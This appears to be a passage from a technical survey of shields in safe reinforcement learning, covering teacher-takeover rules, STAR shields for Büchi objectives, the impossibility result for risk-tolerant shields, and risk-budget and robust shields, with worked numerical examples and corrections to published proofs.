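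A shield cannot raise the return of a policy that already maximises it, because no action then has a positive advantage. It can raise return only by replacing actions that were suboptimal for the reward. A policy with a higher return may also lose more when shielded. At p = 0.01, always going fast is optimal and earns 9.17. The perfect shield lowers that policy's return by 3.17, nearly twice the loss of the policy that goes fast half the time.

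### Guarantees relative to the backup policy

Some guarantees on return are relative to the backup policy μ instead of π. Xue and colleagues prove several for a teacher μ that takes over from a student π. Whether the teacher acts depends on the state and the student's policy there, not on the particular action the student proposes. Let T(s) be 1 in states where the teacher acts and 0 elsewhere. The live activation rate is the average of T(s) over the states that the combined policy π′ visits.

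Their theorems use a weighted version of this rate, here called ω. Each state counts in proportion to the L1 distance between the teacher's and the student's action distributions:

ω = E[ T(s) ‖μ − π‖ ] / E[ ‖μ − π‖ ], with both averages over d^π′.

For example, suppose a coin flip at every step puts the agent in an easy or a hard state, regardless of its actions. The teacher always earns 1. The student always chooses a worthless action in hard states and does so with probability 0.05 in easy ones, so the distance is 2 in hard states and 0.1 in easy ones. If the teacher takes over only in hard states, the live rate is 0.5 but ω = 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952.

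A step in their appendix does compare π′ with the student. With rewards between 0 and 1, it shows that

|V^π′ − V^π| ≤ H² ω E[ ‖μ − π‖ ].

The right-hand side is H² times the average of T(s)‖μ − π‖, so the weighting cancels out. The exact loss formula gives a bound half as large, because action values lie in an interval of length H, and changing the distribution can therefore shift their average by at most H/2 times the L1 distance.

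The main theorems compare π′ with the teacher. The first covers a rule based on similarity of actions, under which the teacher takes over if the student's average log-probability of the teacher's actions is below a threshold ℓ. If S is the teacher's average entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, the theorem says

|V^π′ − V^μ| ≤ √2 (1 − ω) H² √(S − ℓ).

The statement in the main text has V^μ where it should have V^π′, but the proof has the right quantity. The proof also has the wrong sign for the entropy S, with S − ℓ under the root where Pinsker's inequality gives −S − ℓ. With discrete actions the entropy is never negative, so the error only loosens the bound. With continuous actions the entropy can be negative, and the printed expression can then be too small.

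Their second theorem covers the value-based rule, which lets the student act if this lowers the teacher's expected return by at most ε. The theorem in the main text says

V^π′ ≥ V^μ − (1 − ω) Hε.

The theorem's bound on lost return does not hold in general. In the coin-flip example, the student loses 1 per step in hard states and 0.05 in easy ones. With ε = 0.05, the teacher takes over only in the hard states. At H = 100, the combined policy earns 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 less than the teacher, but the theorem allows a loss of only 0.24.

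The error is in the last steps of the proof. The lemma first gives the correct expression, in which each state where the student acts contributes at most ε. The proof then takes out the factor 1 − ω as if ω were the ordinary share of steps on which the teacher acts. The correct bound is

V^π′ ≥ V^μ − (1 − live activation rate) Hε,

which gives exactly 2.5 in the example. The appendix restates the theorem without any such factor, as V^π′ ≥ V^μ − Hε, and that version is true. The proof for the similarity rule makes the same substitution, and the plain rate is the right one there too.

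To turn the value-based guarantee into a bound on L, one must add the difference between the student and the teacher:

L ≤ V^π − V^μ + (1 − live activation rate) Hε

This guarantee is informative only if the teacher's return is nearly as high as the student's. A guarantee relative to the best safe policy would need a separate argument, because π and μ may both be far from that policy.

### Adding safety to a value-based rule

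If the teacher takes over according to a rule based only on reward, failures may not decrease at all. In the running example, a teacher that always goes slow has a value of 6, and letting the student choose one action raises this by 0.173 on average. The teacher therefore never takes over, so the student loses no return and fails just as often as it would without the teacher.

Xue and colleagues add safety by replacing the reward r with r − νc, where ν is the penalty for a failure. Applying the value-based guarantee to this combined reward gives, with the plain activation rate,

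C^π′ ≤ C^μ + [ (1 − live activation rate) Hε + V^π′ − V^μ ] / ν.

The proof has r + νc by mistake, but the definition in the main text has the minus sign that the result requires. Because of the last term, the safety guarantee weakens as the combined policy's return rises above the teacher's.

With ε = 0 in the running example, the teacher takes over only when the penalty ν exceeds 34.6, the return lost per unit of violation avoided, as calculated above. This threshold is more than three times the highest possible return. At exactly 34.6, the student still acts on every step, and the bound is 1.656/34.6 = 0.0478, equal to the unshielded violation value. If a designer set the penalty by intuition, at 10 for instance, the shield would never act.

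### Tests with imperfect teachers

Xue and colleagues tested the value-based rule, in a method they call TS2C, on a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 separate test scenes. The teachers were copies of one driving policy saved at three stages of its training, with high, medium and low performance. In one scene, the student tries to overtake a slow vehicle that the teacher would follow. A similarity rule prevents this, but the value-based rule allows it because overtaking has a higher expected return.

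The teacher's values have to be estimated from data. Xue and colleagues trained ten neural networks on 50,000 steps of noisy driving by the teacher. The teacher took over if the networks' average value estimate for the student's action was more than 1.2 below that for the teacher's action, or if the networks disagreed too much. The thresholds kept takeovers below 5% of steps on average.

With all three teachers, the TS2C students reached good performance within 200,000 steps. Students trained with EGPO, the expert-guided method of Peng and colleagues, or with an older method called Importance Advising did much worse with the medium and low teachers. TS2C students also crashed and left the lane less often during training. Replacing TS2C's value-based rule with a similarity rule led to poor performance.

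In three simulated control tasks, TS2C did better than a standard algorithm without a teacher. EGPO was the best method on one of them, a pendulum with a single control variable, but performed poorly on the other two, which involved walking or hopping robots. Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's action is already close to the best one in the pendulum task, so a rule that keeps the student near the teacher does little harm.

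The results support judging actions by value, but they do not test the bound closely. With a threshold of 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of almost 120 relative to the teacher, while the bonus for reaching the destination is 20. The performance scores also come from trained students driving without the teacher, so they do not measure L for a fixed policy.

### Keeping the loss as small as desired

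For one kind of shield, the designer can make the loss arbitrarily small. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies shields that make an agent keep doing something useful, such as returning to a charging station. The simplest requirement of this kind, a Büchi objective, is to visit a given set of states infinitely often. No single visit has a deadline, so the shield can wait a long time before it interferes.

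Their shields, called STARs, start from a list of the actions that lead towards the required states. A counter goes up by one whenever the agent could take one of these actions but does not, and resets when the agent takes one. The shield multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter α, adds the result to the weight of the required action, then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

Suppose that π takes the only required action in a state with probability 0.02, and α = 0.01. After ten missed opportunities, the probability of taking it rises to (0.02 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.11, and after a hundred it is 0.51. The shield also removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.01, only the required action remains after at most 9,900 missed opportunities, so the agent must take it.

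Anand and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there are values of α and θ for which the shielded policy's discounted return is within ε of the original policy's. They first choose a number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is negligible. With H = 100, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 757 steps. A small enough α then leaves the probabilities of all histories of that length almost unchanged. The shield mostly changes the policy's behavior after that, when discounting has made any lost reward very small. The proof multiplies the change in probability by the number of possible histories, which is extremely large, so it does not provide practical settings for α and θ.

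Postponement does not help when return is measured as the average reward per step over an unlimited run, because late rewards count as much as early ones. Anand and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, using an average-reward version of the performance difference lemma. The loss per step is at most a constant times the average change in the action probabilities. Smaller α and θ reduce that change, because the counters stay moderate on average.

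For example, if a robot earns 1 unit of reward per step at its workplace and the charging station is eight steps away, it loses about 16 units on each round trip. One trip every 1,000 steps lowers its average reward by about 1.6%, and rarer trips lower it by less.

### Why this does not cover ordinary safety shields

Both results require every state to be winning, meaning that the agent can still meet the objective from there. No action is then unsafe, because none can lead to a state from which success is impossible. The average-reward result also requires strong connectivity, so the agent must be able to get from any state to any other with positive probability. If the road to the charging station were one-way, for example, a single visit could permanently prevent the robot from earning more reward.

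The running example does not meet the first condition, because failure is absorbing. A perfect shield must give going fast zero probability from the first step, and the loss is 1.656 for every value of α.

Anand and colleagues' general result on interference excludes such blocking because a shield cannot both forbid an action and stay close to a policy that uses it. The result also excludes actions that the agent may take only finitely many times. The average-reward theorem extends from Büchi objectives to the broader class of parity objectives, but only under an extra condition that makes both kinds of restriction on actions unnecessary.

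They argue that the first condition is not restrictive in practice. A designer can train the agent with a conventional safety shield, so that it learns only within the winning states, and add the STAR afterwards. The guarantee then applies only to adding the STAR, since the baseline policy's return already reflects any loss from the safety shield.

Under strong connectivity, a policy that gives every action a positive probability meets a Büchi objective with probability one even without a shield, but it may visit the target states very rarely. In practice, a STAR helps by making these visits more frequent, and Anand and colleagues tested how much this reduces reward.

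One experiment used 383 generated grid worlds with sides of 5 to 13 cells. In each, a robot was trained to maximise its average reward, and then the shield had to make it visit a separate region repeatedly. This region was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. For comparison, the experiment also tested adding random actions to the policy. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

The STAR produced far more visits to the region than random actions did at a similar average reward. Visits stayed very rare with any amount of added randomness, because the robot wandered over the whole grid and reached the region only by accident. Raising α increased visits and lowered reward, and both effects were stronger in grids where the region was far away.

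## Why a shield that tolerates some risk cannot allow every safe policy

A policy loses no return if the shield leaves it unchanged. When "safe" means that the agent never fails, the perfect shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, because a policy that never fails takes none of the actions that this shield blocks.

Certainty is often unattainable, so designers may instead set a limit ν and call a policy safe if its probability of ever failing is at most ν. Risk is therefore undiscounted here. C^π is the probability that π fails at any time in an unlimited run, and failure is absorbing. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield can still have both of the perfect shield's properties:

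- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent proposes, the shielded policy fails with probability at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield leaves every safe policy unchanged.

For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there are decision processes in which no shield has both.

### Limits on single actions

The obvious way to tolerate some risk is to judge each action separately and block only those that are too dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a shield, the δ-shield. For each action, a model-checking program computes the lowest possible probability of ever failing after taking it. The shield allows an action if δ times this probability is no more than the safest action's probability. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 the shield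 allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never removes the safest actions, so the lowest achievable risk stays the same. This result does not limit the risk the agent actually takes. An example from Heck and colleagues shows why. An agent passes three checkpoints. At each of the first two, it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that causes failure with probability 0.1. At the third, it has no choice and fails with probability 0.1. The limit ν is 0.2.

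The agent fails with probability 0.1 if it takes no shortcuts, 0.19 if it takes one and 0.271 if it takes both. To stay within the limit, it may take either shortcut but not both. The δ-shield cannot enforce this rule. At both checkpoints, the lowest possible risk is 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the detour. If δ is at most 0.526, the shield allows both shortcuts and the agent can exceed the limit. If δ is higher, the shield blocks both shortcuts, which rules out the safe policies that take only one. With twenty optional shortcuts instead of two, the lowest possible risks at each checkpoint would still be 0.19 and 0.1, but an agent that took every shortcut would fail with probability 0.89.

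When the safest action has no risk, the ratio also makes the shield block every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. This happened in all the tasks that Heck and colleagues tested, so they also tried a version that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. That version is the relative-risk rule of Wagener and colleagues with an exact critic and the least-risk policy as backup. Its violation bound, C^min + Hη, grows with the effective horizon H, so it gives no limit without discounting.

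Thresholds for single actions are still common. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every state-action pair and masks the actions that are too risky. One demonstration uses thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation tractable.

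### The impossibility theorem

A shield with memory can handle the checkpoints, because it can allow the second shortcut only if the agent skipped the first. But memory is not enough in general, as a counterexample from Heck and colleagues shows. It has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a safe ending and failure. From the start, the agent moves at random to the left or right room, with probability 0.5 each. In either room, it can choose a safe action, which leads to the safe ending, or a fatal one, which leads to failure. The limit ν is 0.5.

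A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room, left or right, fails with probability 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails.

If a shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, it must allow the fatal action in the left room because of the first policy, and in the right room because of the second. The third policy has the same history and proposal as the first policy in the left room, and the same as the second in the right room, so the shield allows the fatal action in both. The agent then fails with probability 1, so the shield is not safe.

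The same five states work for any ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν and 1−ν. From the start, the agent goes left with probability x, right with probability x, straight to failure with probability ν−x and straight to the safe ending with probability 1−ν−x. Choosing the fatal action in only one room gives a failure probability of exactly ν, and choosing it in both gives ν+x. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

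A shield observes only the path the agent takes, but the probability of failure depends on all possible paths. When the agent is in the left room, neither its history nor the action it proposes shows what it would have done in the right room. This does not matter when ν = 0, because a policy is then safe only if every possible path is safe, and a shield can check each path separately.

### Incurred risk

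A shield can still measure how much risk the agent has taken on the path it observed. As before, let A_C^min(s,a) be the risk advantage of an action relative to the least-risk policy, now without discounting. Let h_k be the observed history up to step k, s_k its last state, and Pr(h_k) the probability of that history given the choices that the agent executed. Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk at step t as

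I_t = Σ_k Pr(h_k) Σ_a π(a|h_k) A_C^min(s_k,a), with k = 0, 1, …, t.

The last term uses the choice that the shield is currently checking, and the earlier terms use the choices already executed.

These are terms of the performance difference lemma. With the least-risk policy as the reference, the undiscounted lemma reads

C^π − C^min = Σ_h Pr(h) Σ_a π(a|h) A_C^min(s,a),

where the sum runs over all possible histories h and s is the last state of each. To prove it, telescope as before. After n steps, the sum equals the average of C^min(s_n), the lowest possible risk from the state reached, minus C^min. This average is at least the probability that π has already failed and at most the probability that π ever fails. The two probabilities meet as n grows, which gives the lemma.

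Incurred risk includes only the terms from the observed path. No term is negative, so the incurred risk cannot exceed the policy's total excess risk C^π − C^min.

In the earlier example, the shortcut at the first checkpoint has a risk advantage of 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The agent survives this shortcut with probability 0.9, so taking the second shortcut as well adds 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The incurred risk is then 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171. This equals the total excess risk, 0.271 − 0.1, because only one path reaches a second choice without failing first.

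### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues allows a choice if the incurred risk stays at or below ν − C^min, and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. This amounts to assuming that the policy would have been as safe as possible on every path not taken.

Every safe policy passes this test, because its excess risk is at most ν − C^min and its incurred risk is no larger. The optimistic shield is therefore strongly permissive, but it has only a weak form of safety. For each single path, some safe policy could have made the choices executed along it.

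At the checkpoints, the optimistic shield allows incurred risk of up to 0.1. It permits a first shortcut, at 0.09, and blocks a second, which would bring the total to 0.171. But suppose the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut, and always takes the second. The coin flip incurs a risk of 0.045. The second shortcut raises the incurred risk to 0.0855 if the agent took the first one and to 0.09 if it did not. Both values are below 0.1, so the shield allows every action, but the overall failure probability is 0.2305, above the limit of 0.2.

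The excess can be much larger. If the agent starts in one of a hundred equally likely rooms, a policy that takes a fatal action in only one room has a risk of 0.01. With ν = 0.01, the optimistic shield therefore allows the fatal action in every room, and an agent that always takes it is certain to fail.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the policy would have been as dangerous as possible on every path not taken. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than those of the most dangerous policy, whose failure probability is C^max. It allows a choice only if this total, the incurred safety, is at least C^max − ν. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

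The pessimistic shield is strongly safe. The incurred safety can never exceed C^max − C^π, so a policy that reaches the required total, C^max − ν, has C^π ≤ ν whatever it does elsewhere. At the checkpoints, the required total is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin flip has an incurred safety of 0.0405, which is too low, so the shield forces the detour. The detour raises the total to 0.081, and the shield then allows the second shortcut. The agent fails with probability 0.19.

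The drawback is that the pessimistic shield also blocks a policy that takes only the first shortcut, even though this policy is just as safe. It does so because, at the first checkpoint, that policy makes the same choice as one that takes both shortcuts. The shield is guaranteed not to interfere only when every policy consistent with the choices so far would be safe.

### Saturated shields

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are strongly safe but cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action in the left room but never in the right, and another does the reverse. Others allow it in both rooms, with probability up to p on the left and up to 1−p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1. The worst policy such a shield allows fails with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1−p) = 0.5.

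Heck and colleagues prove that every decision process has at least one saturated shield, and that every saturated shield allows at least as many policies as the pessimistic shield. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield allows it. It is unsafe because it combines permissions that are safe separately but not together, such as permission for the fatal action on the left and for the fatal action on the right.

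The existence proof does not say which saturated shield is useful for a particular agent. To find one, Heck and colleagues use a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next history in the log and the choice that the agent made there. Tentatively allow this choice, along with the earlier choices that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield allows. For histories outside the log, use the lowest possible risk, since the shield enforces it there.
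4. Keep the new permission if this probability is at most ν, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

The resulting shield is always safe and agrees with some saturated shield on every choice in the log, but it depends on the order of the log. In the two-room example, if the fatal action on the left comes first, allowing it uses up the whole risk limit, so the shield must block the one on the right.

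The shield can also come to allow more choices during operation. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, checks it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode onwards. Updating within an episode would be unsafe, even if each update passed the check. Allowing the fatal action in the left room would pass if the agent arrived there, and allowing the one in the right room would pass if it arrived there, so the agent would fail in either case.

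### Tests of the shields

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in a small corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. For each task, they used three agents (one that ignored safety, one trained to be cautious and one that acted at random) and three values of ν. The table gives results for the drone agent that ignored safety, with ν = 0.2. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged in episodes of 50 steps.

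| Shield | Smaller task: failure probability | Allowed | Larger task: failure probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0.000 | 21% | 0.000 | 16% |
| δ-shield (difference) | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 21% | 0.000 | 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
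| Built during operation | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |

The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than one that allowed only the safest actions. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in both tasks. In the first task, it was also slightly above the unshielded figure, but that difference is sampling error. The shields built from experience stayed within the limit and used most or all of the risk it allowed.

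The δ-shield had no effect in the smaller task. In the larger task, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than any of the guaranteed shields. A local threshold can therefore work well, but checking this requires a separate calculation for each agent.

The log contained a million steps, but about 40,000 were usually enough to nearly reach the final permissiveness. A version that considered only the current state was sometimes better, because it can apply a permission to every history that ends in that state. However, it allowed only 24% of choices in the smaller drone task. These figures measure how much the shield interferes, not how much return is lost.

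### Carrying a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a safe shield that lets an agent come as close as desired to the return of the best safe policy. Building it requires knowing the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards. The method has four steps.

The first step is to compute an upper bound u(s) on the lowest possible failure probability from each state s. The bound must be 1 after failure. Every other state must have an action for which the expected value of u at the next state is at most u(s). Ordinary value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also produces upper bounds.

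Second, we add to the state a risk budget q, the probability of failure still allowed over the rest of the run. It starts at ν, which must be at least the value of u at the starting state.

Third, have the agent declare a budget q′(s′) for each possible next state s′ when it chooses its action probabilities. The shield accepts the choice only if

q′(s′) ≥ u(s′) for every s′, and Σ_a π(a|s,q) Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) q′(s′) ≤ q.

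The first condition ensures that the agent can stay within its budget from whichever state it reaches. The second ensures that the expected next budget does not exceed the current one. Since u is 1 after failure, any immediate risk of failure counts in full against the current budget.

Fourth, let the environment determine the next state, and replace q with the budget that the agent declared for it.

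The safety proof shows by induction on n that an agent with budget q fails within n steps with probability at most q. This is true for n = 0 if the agent has not yet failed. If it is true for n steps, then the probability of failing within n+1 steps is at most the expected value of q′(s′), which is at most q by the second condition. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited run, and an agent that starts with budget ν fails with probability at most ν. The agent always has a legal choice, because it can take the action that satisfies the condition on u and declare q′(s′) = u(s′).

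### A division between two successors

Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.10 and its next action leads to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. In either state it makes one last choice, to go slow or fast, and receives the undiscounted reward even if it fails.

| State | Slow: reward | Slow: risk | Fast: reward | Fast: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

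With exact bounds, u(A) = 0.04 and u(B) = 0. The agent must therefore declare a budget of at least 0.04 for A, and its budgets for A and B must average at most 0.10.

If it declares 0.20 for A and 0 for B, it can go fast in A but must go slow in B. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the most that any safe policy can earn. Declaring 0.04 for A and 0.16 for B lets it go fast only in B, for an expected reward of 0.60. If it divides the budget equally, it can go fast with probability 0.375 in A and 0.625 in B, for an expected reward of 0.656. In all three cases the overall failure probability is 0.10.

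The shield rejects a declaration of 0.20 for A and 0.16 for B because the average, 0.18, is too high. It also rejects 0 for A and 0.20 for B, even though the average is acceptable, because no action in A is safe enough for a budget of 0.

When the agent reaches A with a budget of 0.20, the shield applies the same rule to its last choice. Going fast leads to failure with probability 0.20. Failure requires a budget of 1 and a successful finish requires 0, so the expected budget is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.20. The agent has that much, so the shield allows it to go fast.

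### How close the return comes to the best

When u is exact, the shield excludes no safe policy, so the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. Any safe policy can declare its own true probability of failing from each next state. These probabilities are never below the lowest possible ones, and their average is the policy's current failure probability, so they satisfy both conditions.

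If u is too high, the agent must reserve budget that it does not need. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the lost return shrinks to zero as u approaches the exact values, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below ν. If no policy did, any overestimate at the starting state would exceed ν, and the shield could not start.

A later paper gives a rate. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to uncertain transition probabilities, but their bound also covers known ones. Let e be the largest error in u, and let m be ν minus u at the starting state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss relative to any safe policy is at most

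2H e/(e + m).

With H = 100, m = 0.05 and e = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.4. If the agent follows the least-risk strategy with probability e/(e + m) and the desired safe policy otherwise, the margin m saved in the first case is, on average, just enough to cover the error e in the second.

The 2025 paper tested the shield in six environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest was a version of Pac-Man whose model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which do not affect safety. The shielded agent met the limit throughout training in every environment and reached almost the highest possible return in the four grid worlds. It also achieved much higher returns than two standard algorithms for constrained learning, including the method of Achiam and colleagues. Learning was usually slightly slower than without a shield, and considerably slower in two grid worlds where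 the direct route crossed lava.

### Why the two results are compatible

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. A risk-budget shield also receives a declaration about paths the agent might not take, so the theorem does not rule out a safe risk-budget shield that allows every safe policy.

In the two-room example, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms before it moves at random to one of them. A policy that chooses the fatal action only in the left room declares 1 for that room and 0 for the right, and a policy that chooses it only in the right room declares the reverse. A policy that chooses it in both rooms would need to declare 1 for each, and the shield rejects this because the average of 1 exceeds the budget. The proof of the theorem relied on this third policy producing the same history as the first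 policy in the left room and the same history as the second in the right. When histories include the declarations, no policy that the shield accepts can produce both of those histories.

The failure probability stays at or below ν even if the agent does not act as it declared. If an agent declares 0 for the left room and then proposes the fatal action there, the shield blocks it. A poor declaration can still reduce the return.

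Declaring the budgets in advance prevents the agent from using the same budget on several alternative paths. Keeping a record of past risk would not be enough. The optimistic shield already keeps one, and it fails because it allows this reuse.

If the designer fixes the division instead of leaving it to the agent, the impossibility theorem applies again. Assigning p to the left room and 1−p to the right produces exactly the saturated shields described earlier. Each of these shields is safe but blocks some policies that another division would allow.

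This limits how one can add a risk-budget shield to an existing agent. If the agent's whole policy and the safety model are known, one can calculate the policy's failure probability from each possible next state and use these values as the declarations. A safe policy then runs unchanged and loses no value. These values can't be calculated for a human operator, or for a controller whose choices in other states are unknown. The agent can also learn to make the declarations, but this becomes harder when an action has many possible outcomes. *ProSh* (2025), which uses budgets with a learned critic, restricts its theoretical results to deterministic environments, where each action has one successor. It leaves learning how to divide risk among several successors to future work.

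## Violations when the shield's model or critic is wrong

A risk-budget shield keeps the failure probability within its limit because it uses the true transition probabilities. Most real shields have to estimate these probabilities or the risk of each action directly. Overestimating risk causes unnecessary activations, and underestimating it causes violations.

### How an error becomes a violation

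Suppose that in the running example a designer tests the fast action 50 times before deciding whether the shield should permit it. Its true failure probability is 0.01, so the tests show no failures with probability 0.99^50 = 0.605. If the designer then estimates the failure probability as zero, the shield permits the fast action on every step, and an agent that always goes fast fails within 100 steps with probability 0.634.

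A small error here becomes a large risk when it is repeated, and the agent's choice of actions can increase that risk. If 1,000 state-action pairs each have a true failure probability of 10% and each is tested 50 times, a given pair has only a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, but about five of the thousand will look safe. If one of these five earns a high reward, a learning agent will find it and keep returning to it. The agent may therefore spend most of its time on the 0.5% of pairs that the tests get wrong.

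An average error over past data is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee that must cover every policy. The guarantees below instead assume a limit on the critic's largest error, a set of models that contains the true one, a risk allowance for each step, a limit on the distance from a safe policy, or a limit on how often perception fails.

### A critic with a bounded error

*ProSh* carries a budget B for expected discounted cost, where each unsafe step costs 1 and the run may continue afterwards. Its critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. The agent declares a budget for every action, and the shield raises any declared budget below the critic's estimate. If the average declared budget then exceeds the agent's available budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the declared budgets average 9, the action with the lowest estimated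 cost needs 1 and the agent has 5, the shield substitutes that action half the time (ignoring discounting).

Let e be the critic's largest error for any state and action. If B covers the critic's estimate of the lowest possible cost from the start, then

C^π′ ≤ B/γ + 2He.

The theorem in the main text omits the division by γ that the proof in the appendix requires. The difference is small. With B = 10 and γ = 0.995, the first term is 10.05 instead of 10.

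The proof follows from how the budget changes after an action. The next state's budget is its own estimated minimum cost plus the amount by which the action's budget exceeded the action's estimate. With an exact critic, the expected costs and budgets balance. With an inexact one, the estimate for the action may be too low by e and the estimate for the next state too high by e, so the agent can gain up to 2e of excess budget per step, or up to 2He over the effective horizon. The error 2e plays the same role as σ in SAILR's violation bound.

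The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the error term is 400e. When the budget is 10, keeping this term below 1 requires the critic to be accurate to within 0.0025 in every state. Costs can be as high as 200, and training a neural network does not ensure that it estimates them this accurately.

Random exploration can also use up the budget. Another theorem covers a policy that takes an arbitrary action on a small share of steps. When that share is 0.1%, the bound rises by 33, because a single bad action could in principle lead to violations on every later step.

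The tests used six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10, each repeated with three random seeds. In two tasks with a speed limit, the cost stayed below the limit throughout training. In two tasks that involved driving in circles, the cost stayed below the limit after a short initial period. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. The only method that was consistently safe in those two tasks earned almost no reward.

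*ProSh* proves optimality only in deterministic environments, for an agent given extra starting budget to offset the critic's errors. With the extra budget, the cost bound becomes B + 4He. When outcomes are random, the budget update rule gives every possible next state the same surplus above its minimum, which may divide the budget poorly. In the earlier example with states A and B and a budget of 0.10, the rule assigns 0.12 to A and 0.08 to B, and the expected reward is 0.675, compared with 0.75 for the best division.

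An older approach makes the critic pessimistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training that raises its estimates of the failure probability, and the agent avoids actions whose estimates exceed a threshold. A threshold of zero would prevent every failure if the estimates were never too low and the agent always had an action that met the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw failures at that setting, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. Such a critic also needs examples of failures to learn from.

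### A set of models that contains the true one

In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. They sample each state-action pair many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, for each possible next state. If the model has ψ transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, then all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

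The shield tracks a risk budget as before, but it calculates the expected next budget with the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, the true expected next budget cannot exceed this worst case. The induction for known probabilities therefore still holds, and every policy that the shield accepts fails with probability at most ν.

The confidence level does not fall as the run gets longer, because the intervals are either all correct from the start or not. The proof also allows the probabilities to change during the run, provided they stay within the intervals.

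For a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, τ is 0.00005. If a transition never occurs in N samples, the upper end of its interval is about 10.6/N, which is 1.05% after 1,000 samples and 0.053% after 20,000. Larger models need only slightly more samples per pair, since the 10.6 rises only to 12.9 with 10,000 transitions.

These upper limits never reach zero, so the worst-case risk builds up over long runs. If every action might lead to failure with probability 0.053%, the worst-case risk over 10,000 steps is 99.5%, and no shield can meet a small limit on that risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. In the second case, enough samples can rule out an unseen transition. If the minimum is 1% and an action has led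 to the same state every time, ruling out all other next states takes 1,055 samples at the confidence level above.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety limit at every sample size at which they could be built. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields built from single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is enough to expose large violations but not to confirm that a shield meets a small limit.

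### An allowance for each step

A simpler scheme gives each step a fixed risk allowance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever failing. Let q(s) be this probability from state s, and q(s,a) the probability if the agent takes action a first. At step t, the shield permits action a only if q(s,a) is below an allowance ε_t.

The undiscounted performance difference lemma, with the backup policy as the reference, gives a bound on the total risk. As in the proof for SAILR, only permitted actions can add risk on average, and each has an advantage of at most ε_t. Therefore

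probability of ever failing ≤ q(s_0) + Σ_t ε_t.

If the backup policy is perfectly safe from the start, allowances that sum to ν keep the total risk within ν. The published theorem is stronger because it requires only that q(s_0) be below ν, but its proof leaves out failures that happen while the backup policy is acting.

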